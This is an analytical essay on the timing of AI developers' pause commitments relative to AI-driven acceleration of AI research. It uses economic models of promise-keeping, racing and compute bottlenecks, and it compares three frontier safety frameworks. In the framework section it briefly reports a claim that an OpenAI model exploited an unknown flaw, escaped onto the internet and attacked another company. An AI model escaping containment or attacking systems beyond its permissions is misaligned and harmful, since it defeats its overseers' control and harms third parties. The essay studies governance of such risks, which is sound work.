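# When Pause Commitments Should Take Effect: Before or After AI Speeds Up AI Research

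## Pause commitments, research automation and the argument about timing

A pause commitment is an AI developer's promise to stop or delay training or releasing a model if a named condition is met. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety policies with language of this kind between late 2023 and mid-2024. The condition is usually a dangerous capability, such as being able to help a beginner build a biological weapon. The developer makes the promise in advance and can only guess at the circumstances in which it might have to pause.

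Meanwhile, these companies are handing more and more of their own research to AI. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate it. Once AI speeds up AI research, a company that pauses for three months may fall further behind its rivals than it would have before. The argument about timing is that developers will break pause commitments that take effect after the speed-up, so a commitment that is meant to hold has to take effect before it.

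### The if-then form

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, treats pause commitments as one kind of "if-then commitment". The developer commits to having protections Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying training or release until they are. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire capability. The pause is a fallback that the developer doesn't need if Y is ready in time.

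In Karnofsky's example, the person seeking advice on weapons has a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its refusals. A developer that cannot do both should not release such a model or even store it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear, before any model has crossed the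 tripwire.

A pause commitment's trigger is the condition that brings it into force. It combines an indicator, which is the quantity being measured (here the beginner's chance of success), with a threshold, which is the value at which the commitment takes effect (here 10 percent). Nobody can measure this indicator directly, because that would mean letting people try to build the weapon. Testers therefore use easier tasks that stand in for the real one, and a careful developer sets its threshold low to allow for error. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) planned to test its models each time effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and aimed for tests that would give warning with a sixfold margin to spare.

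The "then" part can also vary. The simplest version is a full stop to training. A milder one is a waiting period, a fixed time during which the developer may not use a new model to improve future models. Another is a research compute cap, which limits the computing power a developer may use to make its models more capable.

### Where conditional pausing came from

Pause commitments took their present form in September 2023. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy on the 19th. A week later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which made the general case for such policies. METR had advised Anthropic on its draft. According to METR, a good policy names the dangerous capabilities at which it would be unsafe to continue, the protections in force, the tests that would give early warning, and how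 outsiders can check that the developer is keeping its word. It must also state whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and the protections cannot catch up quickly.

Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its own safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement that welcomed the British government's interest in such policies, the company called this perhaps the most notable part of the document. It also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, which shows that it saw cost as what might stop it from keeping its word. Anthropic has since dropped the promise to pause.

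By late 2024 Karnofsky counted three developers with fairly detailed frameworks and sixteen companies that had announced an intention to write one. The commitments drew a broad coalition, partly because people who disagreed about AI could sign the same text. Those who thought dangerous models were close expected the commitments to force real protections soon, while those who thought such models distant or imaginary expected to do some testing and little else. A developer's signature is therefore very weak evidence that it would accept burdensome requirements later, because signing required almost nothing of it at the time.

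### Research automation as a range

Research automation means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, so it comes in degrees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how it progressed inside the company. Until 2023, staff wrote their code and documents by hand. Then they began to copy snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they had coding agents, programs that write and edit whole files on their own. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

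AI can automate research to different degrees. At the lower end, a model writes code. Further along, it runs experiments towards a goal that a person has set, and beyond that it designs the experiments too. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial of this last kind. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and left them to propose hypotheses, test them and share their findings. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method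 did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

When AI research is fully automated, a model also chooses the problems, and designs and trains its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in June that it had not reached this stage and that reaching it was not inevitable.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which models help to build better models, which then help to build the next. Anthropic reserves the term for the stage when models build their successors without humans, whereas Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, puts the industry in the "early-to-middle stages" of it now. The looser sense is more useful for drafting a pause condition, because the loop can speed up progress long before humans drop out of it. METR (2026) similarly criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report because its argument missed the possibility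 that AI research could accelerate substantially before full automation. A condition triggered only when a model builds its successor unaided could therefore take effect well after the speed-up has begun.

Two terms distinguish how much of the research work AI does from how much faster AI improves. Labour uplift is how many times more research work staff get done with AI help. The acceleration factor is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did before AI contributed much to the research. Labour uplift has to be much larger than the acceleration factor. Linch explains that AI assistance speeds up research work but does not by itself supply more chips or data, and that each further gain takes more effort because the easiest discoveries come first.

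Simple arithmetic shows the effect of the chips alone. If a share *p* of a project's time goes on human work and AI makes that work *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose that half of a project's time goes to people's work and the other half to waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the people's work four times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast work would only double its speed. Real laboratories can rearrange their work to wait less, so the formula is a reason to expect a smaller speedup for the project than for the labour, but it doesn't predict the actual figure. Anthropic reports the same effect internally, where human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code.

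### Danger triggers and automation triggers

A danger trigger takes effect when a model shows a dangerous capability, such as helping with weapons, and an automation trigger when research automation reaches a stated level. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six tripwires. Five are danger triggers: two concern chemical and biological weapons, two cyberattacks and one persuasion. The sixth concerns AI research. A model would cross it by doing all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar total cost, or by causing, through any mechanism, a dramatic acceleration over the pace of 2022–2024.

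Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposes a numerical automation trigger based on the pace of software progress, meaning improvement from better algorithms, data and tools without extra computing power. Davidson regards AI that could triple the 2020–23 pace as extremely dangerous, and would have a developer pause at double that pace unless strong protections are already in place. Other proposals restrict certain types of activity instead of setting a numerical threshold. In 2024 a group of international scientists suggested a ban on AI that improves itself or other AI unless people have expressly approved the work and take part in it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

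Automated research has been a concern from the start. METR's 2023 text gave it as a case that might call for an indefinite pause, and Anthropic's first policy included "autonomous AI research" in an early guess at what its fourth safety level would cover. Both documents included it because progress could outrun every protection, or a thief could use a stolen model to build more dangerous ones. The argument about timing adds a different reason for concern, which is that automation may change how much a developer gives up by keeping its other commitments. That reason would hold even if automated research were harmless in itself.

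These two reasons may lead to different thresholds. A threshold meant to prevent runaway progress depends on how fast research can go before it outpaces the available protections. One meant to prevent broken promises has to take effect while a company can still bear the losses from stopping, which may be much earlier.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A developer honours a pause commitment only if it can bear the cost of pausing when the promise falls due.
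2. That cost jumps once AI has begun to speed up AI research.
3. Models are likely to meet danger triggers after that point.
4. Developers will therefore not honour pause commitments that rest on danger triggers, and the trigger should come earlier.

The people who designed these commitments seem to have half believed step 1, which is a claim about behaviour, because they included exceptions. METR suggested in 2023 that a developer might keep scaling if rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, provided it said openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky proposes an exception for cases where someone outside the commitments is close to building more capable models, and warns against expecting voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. Davidson, too, would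 let a developer exceed its promised speed limit if keeping to it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Anthropic's original exception was narrower, covering an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards catastrophe, and requiring the company to consult governments first.

Step 2 is an empirical claim about competition and the speed of research. It depends on the lead, the number of calendar months by which one developer is ahead of its nearest rival. Karnofsky's *Sketch* argues that once research is automated, a lead of a few months could quickly give a developer access to vastly more capable models, and that a lead could become self-reinforcing. On that view, a company that pauses loses more than calendar time. Anthropic likewise says that whoever continues while others stop "could inherit the lead".

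Either step can be wrong even if the other is right. Step 2 fails if bottlenecks keep the acceleration factor low, or if rivals stop at the same time, since a shared pause leaves the lead roughly unchanged however fast research had been going. A late pause would then set the developer back no more than an early one, and danger triggers could stay as they are. Step 1 can fail in two opposite ways. A law, or a board determined to keep its commitment, might make a developer pause despite ruinous losses, in which case a late trigger still works. Or the developer might break even promises that are easy to keep, in which case an earlier trigger would not help.

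Step 3 is a forecast, and it is more convincing for the gravest capabilities than for the ones that most early commitments spelled out. Davidson thinks that some of the most extreme risks, those from AI that far surpasses human experts at hacking, persuasion or strategy, may arise only after AI can significantly accelerate its own progress. Karnofsky gives a reason to expect AI to speed up AI research before other kinds of research: developers are especially likely to train their models for AI research, which gives quick feedback and needs little physical work. But a model would only have to match a human adviser to meet the weapons-advice tripwire. In 2023 Anthropic already thought that its constraints for the next level of danger, which included this kind of misuse, might become relevant within a year or two.

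The first three steps do not fully support step 4. They give a reason to doubt late promises, but recommending early ones also requires showing that a pause taken before the danger appears would achieve enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

Research automation is under way in late 2026. Anthropic's AI development is running at about twice its earlier pace, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anyone who accepts the argument about timing must now also ask what developers still have time to do.

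## Working out whether a pause costs more once AI speeds up research

When a trigger takes effect, the developer decides whether to keep its promise by what it believes at that moment. It will pause if

*B* + *P* ≥ *C*,

where *B* is the safety benefit it expects from pausing, *P* the penalty it expects for breaking the promise, and *C* the cost it expects from the pause. All three are the developer's own estimates. *B* includes only the harm that the developer cares about avoiding, which may be a small part of the total, since a catastrophe would fall mostly on other people. For a voluntary promise, *P* consists of angry staff and customers, stricter treatment by governments, and the likelihood that nobody will believe the company next time.

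Step 2 of the argument about timing is that *C* jumps once AI speeds up research. That jump doesn't break the promise if *B* or *P* rises enough to match it. Economists also worked out in the 1970s why a promise can fail even when *C* doesn't rise.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a plan can be the best one available when it is made and still not be worth carrying out when the time comes, a problem economists call time inconsistency. For example, a government may want nobody to build on a flood plain, and nobody would if people believed it would never pay for dams. But people know that once the houses are there, protecting them will be sensible, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a monopoly encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists,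 the public would be better off if everyone could use it freely.

In the two-period version, a policymaker chooses a policy π₁ today and π₂ tomorrow. Other people respond with decisions *x*₁ and *x*₂, according to the functions *X*₁ and *X*₂, and *S* measures how good the whole outcome is. What people do today depends partly on the policy they expect tomorrow. The best plan therefore sets π₂ so that

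∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*X*₂/∂π₂ + ∂*S*/∂π₂ + ∂*X*₁/∂π₂ · [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + ∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*X*₂/∂*x*₁] = 0.

The long last term is the effect that tomorrow's policy has by changing what people do today. By tomorrow, people have already acted, so a policymaker choosing the best action then drops that term and arrives at a different policy. According to Kydland and Prescott, this happens because no mechanism makes future policymakers consider how expectations of their choices affected earlier decisions. It happens even though the policymakers' goals haven't changed and nobody is being short-sighted.

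A pause commitment has the same structure because many of its rewards come early. Safety-minded researchers join the company, governments hold off from regulating it, and other developers may make similar promises. By the time the trigger takes effect, the company has already received these rewards, and it keeps most of them whether or not it pauses. This would be true even if AI never sped up research, so time inconsistency is a reason for a larger *P* but not, by itself, for an early trigger.

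The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about how to create such a penalty in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A party gains from being able to bind itself because others can then rely on its word, so Schelling counted a company's liability to be sued as an advantage. Where no court would enforce a promise, he suggested dividing it into a series of small ones, each worth keeping to preserve the trust needed for the next. This works only while there are more promises to come. A developer that expects the race to be decided within a year has less use for a good reputation afterwards, so *P* may shrink just as *C* grows.

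### What racing models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions can make a team lose. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works safely, 1 − *e* if another team's AI does, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

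If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. At that level, the second team gains nothing by cutting its precautions to get in front. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the formulas give about a 67 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers this to about 42 percent, while having five teams with full enmity raises it to 83 percent. Enmity is part of *C* in the honouring condition, because a developer loses more by pausing if it dreads the particular rival that might overtake it.

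The model doesn't include time, so it doesn't directly compare early and late pauses. Suppose research becomes ten times as fast and the leader's lead in capability also grows tenfold. If full precautions still set the leader back by one unit of capability, it can now take them easily, and the speed-up has made the race safer. If precautions take time, as a pause does, they set the leader back by ten times as much capability, and it is no better or worse off than before. Whether a pause becomes harder for the leader therefore depends on the size of its lead as well as the pace of research.

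### A leader six months ahead

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A rival follows the leader's path six months behind, and the leader pauses for three months. One unit of progress is what either company achieved in a month before AI sped up research. In the faster cases, the leader has already worked at the new pace for at least six months.

| Pace of research | Leader's gap without a pause | Progress given up | Gap after the pause | Lead after the pause |
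|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 units | 3 units | 3 units | 3 months |
| Twice the old pace | 12 units | 6 units | 6 units | 3 months |
| Ten times the old pace | 60 units | 30 units | 30 units | 3 months |

The leader gives up half its lead in every case. At ten times the pace, it gives up ten times as much progress, which makes step 2 sound plausible, but its lead is also ten times as large.

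The result holds for any path *f*, however steep. Without a pause, the leader is at *f*(*t*) at time *t* and the rival, six months behind, is at *f*(*t* − 6). After a three-month pause, the leader is at *f*(*t* − 3), so its lead is three months.

If the leader takes the same pause before the speed-up, it gives up three units at first, but it also reaches the speed-up three months later. Once both companies are working at ten times the old pace, the leader is 30 units ahead instead of 60, exactly as if it had paused after the speed-up. The full loss from the early pause only becomes apparent at that point.

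Step 2 therefore doesn't follow from the speed-up alone. A late pause costs more than an early one of the same length only if the two situations also differ in some other way.

### What can make a late pause cost more

One such difference is a reward for reaching a threshold first. Suppose a company could secure its position permanently by getting 40 units ahead of everyone else. At the old pace, no company gets that far ahead, whether or not it pauses. At ten times the pace, the leader will be 60 units ahead and win if it carries on, but if it pauses it will be only 30 ahead and may not win.

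Karnofsky's self-reinforcing lead would be a prize of this kind, and at least one developer takes the possibility seriously. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

In the example, where leads stay fixed, an early pause would also forfeit the prize. In practice, leads change, and a company that loses three months may win them back through a good idea or a rival's mistake. If it typically recovered half of any lost ground each year, a three-month pause two years before the decisive moment would reduce its lead at that moment by less than one month, while a pause just before it would reduce the lead by all three. A company deciding early may also doubt that the prize exists. If it puts the chance at one in ten, it will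 count only a tenth of the loss.

The result also changes if the rival has more computing power, because it would then progress faster than the leader. Chips already run experiments, and once AI does much of the research, they will run the researchers too. Suppose that after the speed-up the leader makes ten units of progress a month, and its better-equipped rival, which reaches the speed-up six months later, makes fifteen. The rival catches up 18 months after the leader's speed-up began. If the leader pauses for three months during that time, the rival catches up after 12 months instead. The three-month pause therefore shortens the leader's time in front by six months, whereas against a rival with the same pace the leader would have stayed ahead indefinitely. A three-month pause before the speed-up would bring the catch-up date forward by just as much, but it would give the leader more time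 to buy chips before the difference in speed mattered.

Lost revenue is easier to estimate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten times. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 that Todd covered. If a pause stopped a company's revenue growth for three months and growth then resumed at its former rate, revenue would stay 27 percent below its original path for a company growing 3.5-fold a year, and 44 percent below for one growing tenfold.

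A pause in training wouldn't reduce a company's revenue straight away, since the company could keep selling its existing models. It would lose revenue when its next model was late. That loss would then limit research too, because revenue helps pay for the chips used to develop models that bring in more revenue.

Employees may add to the cost of a pause. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* points out that those who want to keep building could break the pause from inside the company, or leave and speed up a competitor. It therefore recommends planning in advance how to keep them content during a pause. Some of them will also own shares, whose value may fall if the company pauses while its rivals advance.

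Finally, a leader may not know how large its lead is. If it thinks any lead from zero to twelve months is equally likely, a three-month pause has a one-in-four chance of losing it first place. The company can accept that risk while little depends on being first, but once being first could be decisive, the risk could be the largest part of *C*. Faster research also makes old information less useful. At ten times the pace, a rival the leader last observed three months ago has since made 30 units of progress instead of three.

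Better information wouldn't necessarily help. In the racing model, with two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is one in two when neither team knows either team's capability, and two in three when both teams know both capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the extra danger to close races, in which the leader cuts its precautions when it can see that its rival is just behind. Knowing more about rivals should therefore make a pause easier for a developer with a long lead and harder for one with a short lead.

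### What can make it cost less

Some rivals depend on the leader for their ideas. In the extreme case, a rival only repeats what the leader did six months earlier. If the leader pauses for three months, the gap shrinks to three months. Later, the rival reaches the point where the leader stopped, finds nothing new to copy, and has to wait three months. The lead returns to six months, so the pause has no lasting effect on it. If half of the rival's progress were its own, the lead would settle at about four and a half months.

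But copying may become harder as research automation advances. A developer that uses its best models internally for months before releasing them gives its rivals less to imitate. A late pause would then lose more of the lead than an early one, which would give step 2 some support.

The benefit of pausing rises as well. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports estimates from interviews with AI researchers that automation could make progress two to twenty times as fast. That speed would leave less time to deal with every other risk from AI. Davidson, who proposed the speed limit described in the previous section, told Transformer that this is the period "where it's most important to go slowly and cautiously". A developer that agrees with him would expect *B* to rise along with *C*.

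Even so, its promise can fail. Suppose that *C* is 10, *B* is 8 and *P* is 3. The developer pauses, because 11 is more than 10. If faster research then doubles both *C* and *B* but leaves the penalty alone, the sum on the left is 19 and the cost is 20, so it carries on. In general, if the speed-up multiplies *B* and *C* by *k*, and *C* is larger than *B*, the promise holds only while

*k* ≤ *P* / (*C* − *B*),

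which in this case means up to a factor of 1.5.

If *B* was already larger than *C*, the developer would have paused at any speed and didn't need a promise. So the commitments at risk are the ones that were changing what a developer would do. This version of step 2 is stronger than the claim that the leader loses a larger share of its lead, because it assumes only that the stakes rise and the penalty stays the same. A commitment that takes effect early passes the test more easily, because the developer discounts both *B* and *C* for the chance that the speed-up never comes, while the penalty for breaking its word is immediate.

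### How strong the feedback loop is

The size of *k*, and how suddenly it rises, depend on a loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research output, and more output produces better models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examined the links of this loop a week after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Davidson measured model capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

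Davidson found that better models increased research labour much more than expected. A moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in the amount of research work AI could do, adjusted for quality.

The link from labour to total research effort is more doubtful, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If computing power were a strict bottleneck, more labour should hardly have helped without faster growth in computing power. Davidson takes the doubling at Anthropic as evidence against a strict bottleneck, but not against one that appears later, which Davidson always thought more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so researchers would not discover or benefit from them until they had more chips.

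Davidson judged the link from research effort back to better models to be a little stronger than before. Some recent progress came because improvements had become easier to find, for instance through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. People who doubt that AI labour caused the speed-up need another explanation for it, so they should raise their estimate of this link's strength even more. Davidson's overall verdict on whether automated research would keep accelerating without more chips was "Still could go either way."

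Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the same loop as a multiplication. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by one percent. Progress keeps accelerating without extra chips or people if

(return to research effort) × (extra research effort from better models) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1.

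They estimate the return to research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources going into research had both been tripling each year. A 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms adds about 6.5 ECI points, so the product exceeds 1 if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

For comparison, Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release that Cunningham and colleagues used as their endpoint, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 percent per point. On this estimate, the loop was too weak to sustain itself. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people were judging their own productivity, and it measures labour rather than all research effort. But the 9 percent is an average over the whole period, so it could also understate the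 recent return, which Cunningham and colleagues think has been increasing. They made the calculation in September 2026, before METR's assessment.

A loop that cannot sustain acceleration still speeds up research. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* treats the loop's contribution as proportional to 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the loop's strength and accelerating progress begins at *r* = 1. The loop makes research twice as fast if *r* is 0.5, five times as fast if it is 0.8, and ten times as fast if it is 0.9. Small errors in estimating *r* therefore matter much more when *r* is close to 1 than when the loop is weak.

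Davidson's best guess was that full automation without runaway acceleration would make software progress 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and growth in computing power accounts for the rest, AI progress overall would be about 2.1 times as fast. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration instead compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

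### Whether computing power limits the speed-up

The need for compute-heavy experiments is the main reason to expect the slower outcome. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes it as the basis of one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep accelerating its own progress on a fixed stock of chips. The strength of this objection depends on how far extra thought can replace extra experiments. Researchers with more time can design experiments better, or learn from small ones what would otherwise require a large model, but they eventually have to test their ideas at scale.

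Economists measure how easily labour can replace computing power with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour can largely make up for a lack of computing power. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits the whole project. When σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra computing power. Whitfill and Wu show that a σ above 1 makes self-sustaining acceleration possible, provided new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. With σ below 1, such acceleration would happen only if a constant number of human researchers could also produce explosive progress, which they consider fairly implausible.

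To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024, as wages rose and computing became cheaper. A model that counts raw computing power gives 2.58, which makes labour and chips look easy to substitute for each other. Their other model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and the estimate falls to −0.10, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

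The data cannot settle which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Writing with Cunningham and others, they cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, a ratio of nine rather than one third. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't alter their estimate of σ if the true ratio was constant, but a change in the ratio over the decade would, and they acknowledge that this could make the result for large experiments badly wrong.

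Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, calculate that allowing for this bottleneck cuts the effective returns to AI research to about a third, which is below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much their output changes. Until a developer publishes the results of such an experiment, outsiders have to infer the strength of the bottleneck from past spending or the overall pace of progress.

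The events of 2026 have not removed the ambiguity. Davidson's case against a strict bottleneck depends on Anthropic having sped up without faster growth in its computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that if AI made researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

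software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45.

Under this formula, quadrupling labour makes progress 2.1 times as fast, and doubling computing power as well makes it 2.9 times as fast. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, and Tadepalli's adjustment reduces that share to less than half. The adjustment is based on Anthropic's incentives, so figures for the company's actual spending on experiments could show that it is wrong.

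Human work may be another bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many interdependent tasks, with better technology gradually reducing the share that only people can do. Abundant AI labour for some tasks cannot fully replace people in the others. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts for a similar reason, since AI might rapidly improve one part of training until another part limits progress. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

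If these limits are strong, the acceleration factor will rise as developers add chips and automate more tasks, perhaps with bursts in between. The cost of a pause will also rise gradually, with no clear date when it becomes high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues similarly that recursive self-improvement has no exact starting moment, though at some stage it has clearly begun. A gradual rise makes it easy for a developer to put off a pause, since waiting another month adds only a little to the cost.

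Limits on computing power also affect how much the leader risks by pausing. The leader keeps its chips during a pause, so a rival with fewer chips would find it hard to overtake through AI labour alone. But a lead measured in months offers less protection against a rival with more chips.

A developer can break its commitment even if the stakes rise gradually. In the example with a penalty of 3, the developer stopped honouring its commitment once the stakes exceeded 1.5 times their original level. If the stakes grow in proportion to the pace of research, Davidson's estimate of 2.1 already exceeds that threshold, even without runaway acceleration.

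## Checking when the pause conditions in existing frameworks take effect

If rising stakes can lead developers to break a pause commitment, it matters whether its trigger takes effect before or after AI speeds up research. Few frameworks make this clear, so readers have to infer it from the wording.

Five questions help in checking when a framework's pause condition takes effect: what the developer measures, what level triggers the condition, what the developer must then do, who decides that a model has reached that level, and what releases the developer from the obligation.

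The answers to the first two questions set the earliest date a pause could begin. A test of what a model can do may give a result before staff use the model for research, whereas a measure of the pace of progress usually detects a speed-up only after it has happened. The required action matters because many conditions call for better security or a written report, which a company can often deliver without slowing down. The choice of judge can delay the pause, since people who would lose out from it have a reason to find the evidence inconclusive. An exception for careless rivals may cancel the commitment when the race is closest.

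### Three current frameworks

The table applies these questions to the research-automation levels in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google DeepMind defined its two research levels in the table in 2025. Its April 2026 update, version 3.1, added "tracked" levels in some domains to give earlier notice of risks.

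| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it measure? | Whether models could replace its research staff, or the pace of AI progress | How much a model adds to research, or the pace of AI progress | The pace of AI progress, or whether a model could replace a research team |
| At what level? | All its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost; or double the pace | High: a mid-career engineer's help for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or five times the pace of 2024 for several months | Progress substantially faster than in the past; or a whole team's work at similar cost |
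| What must follow? | Security research, logging of critical development work, alignment tests and a reviewed report | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to development until the company has set suitable safeguards | Stronger security, and an approved safety case before general release |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board in some cases | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; the board can overrule them | An internal governance body |
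| What lets it out? | The strictest measures are only recommendations to the industry | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similar model without similar safeguards | It regards security as fully effective only if the rest of the industry adopts it |
| Before or after the speed-up? | After, unless the company acts on a forecast | High: near the start. Critical: after | After |
| Pause, security or report? | Security and a report; a delay only in narrow cases | High: security. Critical: a pause | Security, and a possible delay to release |

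OpenAI's High level is the earliest of these. It concerns labour uplift, and a company could give every researcher the equivalent of a skilled assistant while its acceleration factor was still close to 1. But when a model reaches that level, OpenAI is obliged only to improve its security.

OpenAI's halt takes effect at the Critical threshold. If research ran at five times its 2024 pace for three months before OpenAI judged the speed-up to be sustained, the company would already have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. But research might never reach the fivefold speed-up, since Davidson estimates only a 3.3-fold speed-up from full automation without runaway acceleration. The halt would then depend on OpenAI deciding that it had a superhuman research agent.

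The halt would last until OpenAI had specified safeguards for the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the second version, notes that the company had not yet done so. OpenAI therefore has some control over when the halt ends as well as when it begins.

Cyberattacks have already tested how OpenAI judges which capability level its models have reached. In July 2026 Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that an OpenAI model had exploited an unknown flaw in the company's code, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. He argued that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works". OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, as High, but it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities for a newer model. Outsiders have to wait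 for such an announcement to know when a pause is due.

Google DeepMind's pace-based level takes effect after the speed-up, because it requires progress to have accelerated. The main restriction is on release, which requires an internal body to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Restricting release alone would do little about research automation, since a company can speed up its research with a model it never releases. Google DeepMind (2025) addressed part of this problem by extending its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models at its advanced research levels. However, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, finds that the company relies on its own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

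Anthropic can act before a speed-up shows in the data, because its threshold covers a doubling that it observes or expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company used this wording in November 2026, when it declared the threshold met on the basis of future models. Meeting the threshold mostly leads to work that the company would want to do anyway. For example, one of its plans for that threshold is to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed a goal of this kind, for safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, on October 6, a month before it declared the threshold met.

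So the earliest research level requires security measures, and the only general promise to stop development takes effect after a large speed-up. A drafter who accepts the argument about timing would want to reverse that order.

### Exceptions for rivals

OpenAI added its exception in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model that presented a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. To use the exception, OpenAI must confirm that the risks in the wider world have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep stronger protections than the rival has.

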